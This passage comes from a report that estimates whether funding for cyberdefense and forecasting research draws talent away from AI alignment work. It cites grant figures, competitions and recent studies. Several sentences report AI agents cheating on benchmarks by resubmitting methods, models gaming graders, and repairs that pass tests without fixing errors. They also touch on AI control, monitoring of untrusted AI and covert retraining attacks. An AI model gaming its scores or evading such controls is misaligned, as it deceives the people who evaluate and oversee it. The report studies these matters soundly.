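Money also has to pass through grantmakers, the people who find, investigate and recommend projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers in AI safety worldwide. (The staff numbers in the table are higher because they include operations and communications.) Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that for each grantmaker Coefficient Giving fails to hire, millions of dollars usually stay in an account for another year. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than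 $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend.

Both sources have an interest in this conclusion. Muehlhauser was advertising vacancies at Coefficient Giving, where he works, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. His account of what the shortage has forced Coefficient Giving to do, such as closing one of its calls for proposals, provides some independent support. The shortage may have eased since he wrote in May. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles.

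Readers disputed the argument. One, who has evaluated grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked how they could lack money if so much was idle. Muehlhauser replied that an organization may want a wider range of funders, may still be waiting for someone at Coefficient Giving to look at its plans, or may have additional work that is worthwhile but below Coefficient Giving's standard. An alignment organization can therefore be short of money while its largest potential funder has plenty, and the last reason could apply even without a shortage of grantmakers.

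Small alignment projects still compete for funding. A fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. How many of the others deserved support is unknown, so these figures are also only a loose guide to H.

The shortage of grantmakers causes a loss that the formula leaves out, because systemic and alignment proposals take up the same people's time. Someone who directs $30 million over 230 working days spends nearly eight days on each million. Suppose a grantmaker has eight days left this year and could investigate either a new $1 million forecasting project or a $3 million expansion of an alignment organization. If they choose the forecasting project, the expansion is delayed, and at $250,000 per researcher-year, alignment loses up to 12 researcher-years next year, provided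 the organization could have found the people. The loss is the same even if the forecasting money comes from a donor who would never support alignment.

The grantmaker spends the eight days before the funder decides whether to approve the project, so refusing it does not recover the time. A funder short of grantmakers should therefore consider alignment when choosing which proposals to investigate, and look especially carefully at small systemic proposals that would take as long to assess as much larger alignment grants.

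### What AI research agents change

AI agents that can plan and run experiments may soon do much of what Iterators do. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, a reversal of 2024 preferences. They had seen senior engineers get much better results from coding agents than juniors do, because juniors often accept bad code without noticing. MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so it is hard to know how much to trust such predictions. More recent experiments support part of this prediction.

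Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten common alignment failures to work on, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on several safety benchmarks. It then looked at what the other agents had tried and proposed a new method. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

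The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results.

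The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an employer would pay for that ability to make 150 attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and the researchers received $150 an hour. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

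All of this work aimed to improve a score that people had chosen. People also had to guard against cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Problems with no agreed measure of success, such as how to supervise a system on tasks that people cannot judge, remain harder to hand over to agents.

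Choosing what to work on is one such problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had a clearly higher score and the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

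With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Still, being good at other tasks does not seem to make a model good at this one. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

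Tests outside AI safety show a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models often found the right topics but seldom the specific approaches. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed follow-up experiments and chose among them. Some of the newest models proposed good experiments, but there was no evidence that an agent's final choice was better than the first experiment it wrote down.

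Agents therefore change whose departure would hurt alignment research most. If a systemic project hires away an alignment researcher whose main strength is running many experiments on measurable problems, agents can increasingly make up for the loss. They cannot yet replace someone who knows which alignment problems are worth working on or who notices when an impressive score is meaningless. In the formula, q may now be falling for good experimenters and rising for researchers with good judgment about alignment.

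Alignment organizations can also buy agents' time, in addition to researchers' time. In the $1 million example with one waiting candidate, the organization had $750,000 left over. That would pay for nearly 190,000 agent-hours at $4 each, not counting the cost of the computers that train the models. One researcher could check only a small fraction of the results. The leftover money is worth more than the formula implies, but how much more depends on how many people can direct the agents and check their work.

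### Whether employers would hire systemic researchers

None of these surveyors reports asking alignment employers whether they would hire people from cyberdefense, forecasting or cooperative AI, or how often they had done so. The surveys can help a funder identify the binding constraint, but they give only indirect evidence about substitutability.

The job board's tags record the main requirements of a job, but they don't show whether a person who does one job well could do another. A post on an alignment team and one on a forecasting project could both be tagged "research" and "software engineering" and still differ in what alignment employers find scarce, such as the ability to choose a good research question without help.

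Some future alignment work may suit systemic researchers better than current vacancies. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to predict which failures the next generation will have. They also suggest forecasting whether an experiment will succeed before running it. Both projects need someone who can build and test forecasting models, but they would also need to understand alignment well enough to choose what to predict.

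A funder could get more direct evidence at little cost by showing alignment employers the CVs of a proposed systemic team, with the team's permission, and asking which people they would interview. The funder should also ask what each person would need to learn and whether anyone on the employer's staff would have time to teach it.

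## Whether cyberdefense researchers could do alignment research

Alignment employers would probably judge members of a cyberdefense team differently, because cyberdefense covers several kinds of work. Some cyberdefense researchers train and test machine-learning models every day, so they already do much of what an alignment team does. Others write software-analysis tools or defend computer networks against intruders, and their work overlaps less with alignment research.

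### The daily work of each role

*Model developers* train and test models that find or repair flaws in software. They collect examples of faulty code, train a model on them or write instructions for an existing one, run it on unfamiliar programs, and read through the failures. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts, to teach a model which parts of a large program to look up before it writes a repair.

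An alignment researcher might use the same method to study whether a model learns to deceive its grader. Model developers therefore already know how to run experiments on large models, design tests and catch a model that games them. They mainly lack knowledge of alignment itself, such as why a model might come to pursue the wrong goal, what evidence would reveal this and which remedies have failed.

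*Program analysts* build tools that examine software. Some tools run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and others analyze the code without running it. Program analysts who specialize in formal verification prove that a program does what its specification requires. Like alignment researchers, program analysts test systems adversarially, and many now build the software in which AI agents run. But few of them need to train a model or work out whether a change in training really altered its behavior. Formal verification also requires a precise specification, and nobody can write one for human values.

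*Security engineers* decide who can access which systems, install fixes, watch for signs of a break-in and respond when one happens. They are used to planning for malicious insiders, which is useful preparation for confining an AI agent that may not be trustworthy. But most would have to learn both machine learning and how to do research. An alignment organization might hire a security engineer to protect its models, but that would not add to its alignment research staff.

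### Who built the winning systems in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows which of these people a large cyberdefense project attracts. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran on their own for about 143 hours (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

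Four of the finalists were based at universities and three at companies, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech professor Taesoo Kim, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York cybersecurity company, came second, and Theori came third. Theori calls itself an "offensive security firm" in TechNode Global's *Theori Wins $1.5 Million Prize at DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), but DARPA describes its staff as a mix of AI researchers and security professionals.

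Team Atlanta published the most about its members. Its *Our Team* lists 46 people: 15 at Georgia Tech (including Kim, who was also a vice president at Samsung), 11 at Samsung's research arms, six at KAIST and three at POSTECH (both Korean universities), two elsewhere, and nine with no employer listed. None of the listed employers is an alignment organization. The team's first announcement mentions past winners of well-known hacking contests, and Kim told Georgia Tech (2025) that the team had started out "as AI skeptics".

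Most of the members' listed tasks are program analysis or the engineering that supports it. Seven people built AI agents to find or trigger bugs. The three from POSTECH worked on repairs, mainly with their own models, as their leader explains in Park (2025), *DARPA AIxCC Winner!*. Other members may have trained models too, since the roster gives no specific task for most of the repair team. Even so, a funder who counted all 46 members as machine-learning researchers would greatly overestimate how many there were.

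The skeptics on Team Atlanta learned to use language models well. The team tried many ways of prompting the models, tested its agents daily on its own benchmark, and built several specialized agents because one general agent was harder to get right. This is good evidence that program analysts can learn to build and evaluate AI agents within two years. It is weaker evidence that they could run alignment experiments, because the team mostly used models that AI companies had already trained.

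Winning also took less machine-learning research than the competition's name suggests. Zhang and colleagues later tried standard methods on the final's 63 planted flaws, under laboratory conditions. Ordinary automated bug-finding with no language model found 34 of them, and a simple AI agent could repair 31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third even though they stopped working partway through the final. For an alignment employer, a high score is therefore mainly evidence of excellent engineering.

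### What the winners did next

Kim and several teammates went to Microsoft. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, he recalls that after the victory "we thought about which company to join", and that Microsoft offered the best opportunities for finding vulnerabilities. He now leads a lab there that aims to fully automate this work. Two of the team's former postdoctoral researchers, Cen Zhang and Dongkwan Kim, also listed Microsoft as an affiliation in 2026.

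Team Atlanta gave half of its prize to Kim's laboratory at Georgia Tech to fund more research on automated security, scholarships and running its system on open-source software. All three winning teams told CyberScoop they would put most of the money into further research and development or look for ways to commercialize their systems, and none of these plans involved alignment.

People's jobs after a project are only indirect evidence about p, the share who would have done alignment research without it. Two years of work on automated security, followed by a famous victory, would have made security jobs more attractive and easier to get. Their jobs before the competition are better evidence, and those were also mostly in security. Still, p may be higher for a project whose funder specializes in AI safety. DARPA recruited from the security world, while a safety funder's advertisement would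 also reach people considering alignment jobs.

### The security workers who are in short supply

Security engineers and program analysts have many other options, including security work that matters for AI safety. Chaver's survey of AI security, which she calls relatively shallow, gives an idea of how many people do this work. She leaves out heavy machine-learning research, so the people she counts are mostly security engineers and program analysts rather than model developers.

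Chaver listed the organizations in each area and estimated how many people at each one had contributed to relevant projects.

| Area | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting models and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use powerful models | 2–10 |
| Verifying what large computing centers are doing | 20–30 |
| Getting work safely from untrusted AI | 5–15 |
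| Detecting and stopping rogue AI deployments | 1–5 |
| Measuring AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks | 70–80 |
| Tracking incidents | 5–10 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Securing AI-generated code | 120–150 |
| Watermarking and proof of origin | 150–200 |

The first six rows are her list of neglected priorities. She estimates their total at about 120 people, or the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full time. The counts probably omit independent and unpublished work.

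Chaver expects the best-resourced area, responding to AI's cyber capabilities, to receive still more money from the US government and OpenAI. The AI Cyber Challenge is part of this area. She lists DARPA and Trail of Bits among the organizations securing AI-generated code. A project with a new grant in this area would hire from a field with established employers and paying customers, and its staff could easily return to that field if the grant fell through.

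Chaver finds that mid-career security engineers who have worked at AI companies, at large cloud providers or in national security are scarce. The priorities she considers neglected also need founders, and people who can write standards or persuade governments and companies to adopt them. Academic security researchers and formal verification specialists would be useful too, although she warns that academics can be hard to fit into projects meant for practical adoption.

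Hiring one of these engineers with a cyberdefense grant may therefore take talent from other AI safety work without taking any from alignment. If the grant pays an engineer from a cloud provider to protect hospital networks, no alignment organization loses an employee, but a team trying to prevent the theft of a powerful model may lose its best candidate. A funder who values that team's work should count this loss separately, because the formula for alignment's loss doesn't include it.

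Two rows in the table are close to alignment. Research on getting useful work from AI that may be misaligned, often called *AI control*, needs people who can design permissions and monitoring for an untrustworthy worker, which security engineers have done for human workers for decades. Chaver thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will take up this problem or the problem of rogue deployments. Control research tries to limit the harm a misaligned system can do rather than make it aligned. But many organizations do both, and a funder who counts control as alignment should use a higher p for security engineers.

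### Careers that combine security and alignment

Sangdon Park, who led the POSTECH group on Team Atlanta, has worked on both cyberdefense and alignment. According to POSTECH, he finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021, was then a postdoctoral researcher under Kim at Georgia Tech, and is now an assistant professor at POSTECH. He lists his interests as AI and "AI Alignment/Trustworthy AI", with computer security as one of several applications.

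His publications since then fit that description. The ACL Anthology's page *Sangdon Park* lists a paper on a benchmark for "kill switches" that stop a malicious AI agent from outside. The paper presents the benchmark as a contribution to the study of corrigibility. Another of his papers is about training AI agents after their initial training. Park could very probably do alignment research full time, and some of his current work already comes close to it.

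Minjae Lee, one of Park's doctoral students, moved toward security. Lee was a joint first author of a 2024 paper on controllable language models, which appears in Park's *Publication* list, and also worked on repairs for Team Atlanta. A project like Team Atlanta's can occupy someone with skills that alignment teams want. But Lee stayed at the same university with the same supervisor, so without the competition he might have written another paper on trustworthy AI rather than taken an alignment job.

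Taesoo Kim also co-authored the 2024 paper. He has spent his career in security, and when he was free to choose a new employer, he chose one where he could look for vulnerabilities. His case shows why ability is a poor guide to p, since a security professor who can contribute to a paper on controlling language models may still not want to leave security.

These three men are a very small sample, since they know one another and worked on the same project. Still, the one who most clearly belongs to both fields started in machine learning and added security. Someone who moved from program analysis or network defense into alignment would be much better evidence that people in those roles could do alignment research, but Team Atlanta's published career histories include no such person.

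### How AI changes the labor that security research needs

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

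Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK uses, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no working system.

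A second result shows that checking an AI's findings can still take a lot of human labor. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption standard. The model needed about a week to find the main idea, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because the researchers could run the whole attack and see that it worked. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, also cautions that the two results are very different in quality.

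Software repair has the same imbalance. When Zhang and colleagues had a general coding agent repair the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, model usage cost about $120, and checking the repairs by hand took someone a week.

Security projects may therefore need fewer specialists to search for flaws and more people who can direct AI agents and judge their results. Alignment organizations also want people with these skills. The average member of a future security team could be much more likely to be able to get an alignment job instead, but the team could also be much smaller.

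In the earlier $1 million example, suppose one candidate is waiting for an alignment job and people from the systemic project would each produce 0.8 there. If the grant employs four program analysts with a p of 0.05, alignment loses 1.16. If it employs one generalist with a p of 0.3 and spends the other $750,000 on model usage, alignment loses 1.24. The sixfold increase in p adds only 0.08 to the loss because the grant employs a quarter as many people. A funder should therefore ask how much of a cyberdefense budget will go to salaries before spending much time estimating p.

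### Whether a habit of looking for failures is enough

Some people expect security specialists to do well in alignment research because they habitually ask how a system could fail and assume that someone or something will try to make it fail. This habit, often called the *security mindset*, is useful when a model looks safe only because nobody has tested it hard enough.

The AI Cyber Challenge is a good example of what the habit can catch. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI agents, and 20 of 53 repairs from one and 26 of 57 from the other passed every automatic check, but security experts who read them found they were wrong. Some stopped a program from crashing without fixing the underlying error, or changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. Alignment researchers face the same problem when a model learns to satisfy its grader instead of doing what people want, as the boat-racing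 program did. Someone who has spent years distrusting passed tests should be good at noticing this.

After noticing a failure, an alignment researcher also has to explain why it happens, design an experiment that could disprove the explanation, and develop a training method that removes the failure rather than just hiding it. A specialist who breaks ten safety tests in a week may not know how to do any of this. Security specialists with research experience, such as academics who work on program analysis, have an advantage here over those who have only defended networks.

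Security work also usually starts with a clearer idea of failure, such as a program crashing or an intruder reading a private file. Team Atlanta says that combining many AI agents works only when there is a reliable way to check whether their answers are correct. Chaver sees it as an advantage that security problems are well defined and have many established techniques, whereas other technical safety work is more speculative. Someone who likes security for this reason may be frustrated by alignment, where researchers often have to decide what counts as a failure before they can look for one.

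Kim's group at Microsoft uses debate between AI agents to check suspected software flaws. One agent argues that the flaw is real, while another, playing the software's developer, defends the code. Alignment researchers have studied debate as a way to supervise AI on questions that people cannot easily judge. Kim's group can settle many disputes by making the program crash, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model is secretly pursuing a different goal has no comparable test. Someone from Kim's group would bring valuable experience of running debates but would still have to learn how to tell when the winning side is wrong.

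Anthropic's AES result gives a rough idea of how long it takes to learn a new field. The researchers were not cryptographers, and they spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the model's claim and write the paper. If a good security researcher could learn alignment equally fast, they might need a month or two of preparation to check one alignment result. Choosing a promising question of their own would take longer, and for that, MATS's estimate of six months or more of training for experimenters from outside the field seems more realistic.

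The security mindset is therefore a good reason for an alignment team to hire a security specialist as a tester or adviser, but it is weak evidence that the specialist could replace one of the team's researchers.

### The likely diversion share for each role

These ranges are judgments rather than measurements. They apply to a project that an AI safety funder pays for and advertises fairly widely.

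| Role | Diversion share (p) |
|---|---|
| Model developers | 0.10–0.35 |
| Program analysts | 0.01–0.08 |
| Security engineers | 0–0.03 |

Model developers get the highest range because they could do much of the work and some, like Park, are already interested in alignment. The range is well below 1 because they can also work for universities, security companies and AI companies' product teams, and because alignment employers prefer candidates whom a trusted colleague can recommend. The figure could easily be above 0.35 for a developer who has recently applied for alignment jobs, and is probably below 0.10 for one whom the project recruits at a security conference.

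The main evidence on program analysts is Team Atlanta. Most of its members came from security laboratories, and they stayed in security in the later moves that they and their employers describe. The upper end is 0.08 because some now build and test AI agents, and because a safety funder's advertisement might attract more people interested in alignment than DARPA's did. Specialists in formal verification belong near the lower end unless they have already worked on AI systems.

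Security engineers would need the most retraining to do alignment research. They also have the least reason to retrain, because nearly half of the AI companies' safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board listed information security skills, so an engineer who wants to help make AI safe can do so without changing profession. If the funder counts AI control as alignment, a range of 0.02 to 0.10 would be more reasonable.

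For a project with three security engineers and one model developer, these figures imply that alignment would lose between 0.1 and 0.44 people on average. Nearly all of that loss comes from the chance that the model developer would otherwise have gone into alignment. The loss of output could be even smaller, because researchers tend to have less impact when they move far from their previous work. A funder who has time to investigate only one team member should ask the model developer what other jobs they are considering.

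## Whether forecasting researchers could do alignment research

Forecasting researchers are an even more varied group than cyberdefense researchers. Some train language models to predict events, which is close to what many alignment teams do. Others study human judgment, run prediction websites or measure how fast AI is improving.

### Training and daily work

*Judgment researchers* study how people predict events and how best to combine their predictions. Most trained in psychology, economics or statistics. They write questions, recruit forecasters, run tournaments and analyze who did well. Much of this work relies on proper scoring rules, which reward people for stating the probability they really believe. One is the Brier score,

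(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is b expects a score of b(1 − f)² + (1 − b)f², which is lowest when f equals b, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Forecasting researchers score people's predictions with a formula that alignment researchers can also use to test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But alignment researchers also need to train models and investigate why models behave as they do, and most forecasting researchers would have to learn this from the beginning. They would be most useful to an alignment team in experiments with human subjects, such as a test of whether people can pick the right side in a debate between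 two AI models.

*Platform builders* build and run prediction websites and forecasting tools, word questions precisely and decide how each question turned out. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarizes 11 analyses that Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, ran between October 2024 and May 2026. Many of them compared AI forecasters with professional human forecasters on the same questions. Someone who builds such comparisons could help an alignment team test its models, but so could many software engineers who have never worked on forecasting.

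*Forecasting modelers* train language models to forecast, or build software in which a model searches for news, weighs it and gives a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) is a typical project. It took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, had another AI system summarize the background to each, and rewarded small open models for giving probabilities close to the market price. The trained models beat Claude Sonnet 3.5, a larger model. Other modelers produce their own questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, turns daily news into training data on a large scale.

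Researchers who train forecasting models would recognize most of the steps in an alignment experiment. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced deception and other failures, retrained small open models and measured the results on benchmarks, as forecasting researchers do. Forecasting researchers are also used to distrusting good scores, because a model can seem to forecast an event well if it has already processed text about that event. Like model developers in cyberdefense, they mainly lack knowledge of alignment itself.

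Forecasting researchers also work on questions whose answers eventually become known. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2022) gives this as a reason to study forecasting, since people want models to be truthful even on questions too hard for people to answer, and forecasting questions are hard at first but easy to grade later. An alignment researcher supervising a model's work on an open scientific problem may never find out whether the work is right. Forecasting is therefore good practice for part of alignment, but a forecasting researcher who moved to alignment would have to learn to work without known answers.

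*Progress researchers* measure what AI can do and predict what it will do next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Other progress researchers survey experts or write scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI could soon surpass people. Testing agents is close to alignment research because both involve designing tasks, running models and checking for cheating. Surveys and scenarios are closer to policy research.

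### Who wrote the machine-learning papers

Zou and colleagues carried out the kind of project that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had proposed a year earlier. They collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date, so that a model answering a question about the past could read only what people knew at the time. Their best model got 65 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92 percent for the combined human forecasts.

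*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) has ten authors, at least six of whom have also published on alignment. Andy Zou, Mantas Mazeika, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks had earlier worked with others on *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which is about getting game-playing agents to avoid immoral actions. Owain Evans was on a team that found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously on unrelated tasks.

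The overlap continued in later papers. Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt wrote *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). The first three then worked with four people from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) on *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen et al., 2024), a test that uses only questions about the future, so that no model can have seen the answers.

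Chen later joined the Anthropic Fellows Program and led the August 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers. This is the clearest known move from forecasting into technical alignment. Halawi and Zhang have also published on AI safety, in areas that Hendrycks and colleagues would call robustness and monitoring. Halawi studied how an attacker can secretly retrain a model to obey harmful requests, and Zhang studied how to locate the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. The overlap does not include the four from FRI, among them Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

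These careers are strong evidence that people who train forecasting models can do good alignment research, but weaker evidence about what a typical modeler would do without a forecasting grant. Most of the 2022 group worked on alignment before or alongside forecasting, and several belonged to a small circle at Berkeley who chose forecasting partly because they thought it would make AI safer. Someone who comes to forecasting from finance or mainstream machine learning has shown no such interest in AI safety.

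Counting authors also overstates how much alignment work forecasting displaced, because researchers often work on several papers at once and a paper with ten authors rarely takes ten researcher-years.

On the other hand, a grant can displace alignment work without anyone changing jobs. If a funder pays Steinhardt's group for a year of forecasting, a student there could have written an alignment paper instead without finding a new employer, supervisor or trusted referee. For that student, p could be far higher than for a similar student elsewhere. The grant may also take up some of Steinhardt's own time, which matters more if alignment is short of supervisors.

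Chen's move could count in favor of forecasting grants. MATS found that fellowships help employers judge people they don't know, and Chen's earlier papers on forecasting may have helped Chen get a fellowship. If so, the forecasting work added a researcher to alignment. But Chen might have moved into alignment research sooner without it.

### Newcomers and their other options

Forecasting research has changed a lot since 2022. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen built most of these systems, and general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, cites work from a forecasting workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Logically Consistent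 Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites a project by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to train models to predict world events.

Modelers can earn a living from forecasting without a grant, and some may earn a great deal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes two founders Alexander met. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the other said his was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believed them, although people who had lost money would have had less reason to talk about it. A modeler with such prospects is less likely to take an alignment job if a grant falls through.

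Some professional forecasters will need other work as AI catches up with them, but few have the training for technical alignment research. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) found that by the spring of 2026, the professionals on Metaculus were only slightly ahead of the AI forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changes his mind and mentions that he has been working with Preseen.

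### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

In 2026, forecasting lost its dedicated fund at one of its main funders. This could have provided unusually direct evidence about what forecasting researchers do when they lose funding.

Coefficient Giving announced a call for projects on AI and forecasting in its December 2025 newsletter. Its *Request for Proposals* lists planned funding of $8 million to $10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. At $250,000 per researcher-year, that total would pay for 32 to 40 researcher-years of alignment research.

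The call was likely to attract people from very different talent pools. Coefficient Giving valued a background in machine learning, but also experience as a forecaster, success in building popular apps, or a doctorate in a field such as statistics, cognitive science or decision science. Part of the call, on "sound reasoning" by AI, invited tests of whether models make truthful statements, express appropriate confidence and explain their own answers accurately. Such tests are close to the work on honest AI that Woodside and Hendrycks count as alignment, so an applicant for this part might well have a high p.

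Applications closed on February 7, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two dates, does not mention the closure.

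Other parts of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had funded forecasting before. *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records a grant of $532,400 from the organization's budget for risks from advanced AI to compare the forecasts of people and language models.

The closure may mean that each remaining forecasting grant takes more away from alignment research. When the Forecasting Fund turned down a project, the money would normally have funded another forecasting project. Navigating Transformative AI also pays for technical safety research, so the same money could now go to an alignment team. In the $1 million example with ten candidates waiting, the loss to alignment rises from close to zero to four researcher-years, even though the project and its staff are the same.

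One reader commenting on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* put the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund at $15.9 million. That is about a tenth of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving says it gave to technical AI safety that year, up from $46 million in 2024. No public record shows how much of the forecasting money later went to alignment.

There is also no public record of where the fund's staff went. Benjamin Tereick had led the fund since 2023. His staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*, lists a doctorate in economics and research at Oxford on incentives for long-term forecasts, which would make him a judgment researcher as this report uses the term. Coefficient Giving's regular updates during 2026 announce many new hires and calls for proposals but do not mention what he or his colleagues did next.

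More is known about a separate group of staff who worked on AI strategy. The chief executive's letter says that Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith left in 2025, and recommends METR and Forethought as good places for such work. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models, which is arguably alignment research. He is a philosopher who had written at length about why AI systems might seek power, so his move is weak evidence of what an economist who runs forecasting tournaments would do.

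The best-known grantees have stayed in forecasting. FRI was still updating ForecastBench in July and discussing future research with Alexander in November. Metaculus (2026) opened a new tournament on August 28. But these organizations had other income, and people who lost all their funding would be much better evidence. Coefficient Giving has not published a list of the applicants it turned down, so a funder would have to ask what happened to them.

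### The 2026 dispute

Marcus Abramovitch published the post calling for an end to forecasting grants soon after the closure. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He now works at Mechanize, an AI company. He argues that people in effective altruism started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. After so much spending, he says, they should be able to point to decisions it has improved.

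His estimate of nearly $100 million includes tens of millions for FRI, millions a year for Metaculus, and millions each for several smaller organizations. At $250,000 per researcher-year, $100 million would have paid for 400 researcher-years of alignment research if enough suitable people had been available. His other estimate, thousands of person-years, is several times larger than 400 because it includes part-time and unpaid forecasting.

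A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization on Abramovitch's list, replied that the Centre had not received millions in funding and had earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch said he had taken his totals from Coefficient Giving's spreadsheets and would correct the post. The error is small compared with $100 million, but it suggests the total is only approximate. The representative also agreed with much of the criticism and thought forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it for platforms and research.

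Another reader estimated that forecasting gets only about $10 million a year of the money available for AI and other long-term risks, even counting METR and *AI 2027*. That is hard to reconcile with the $15.9 million for the Forecasting Fund alone. What counts as forecasting also matters for talent, because METR's staff test AI agents every day and could plausibly join an alignment team. Without them, the field consists much more of people who could not.

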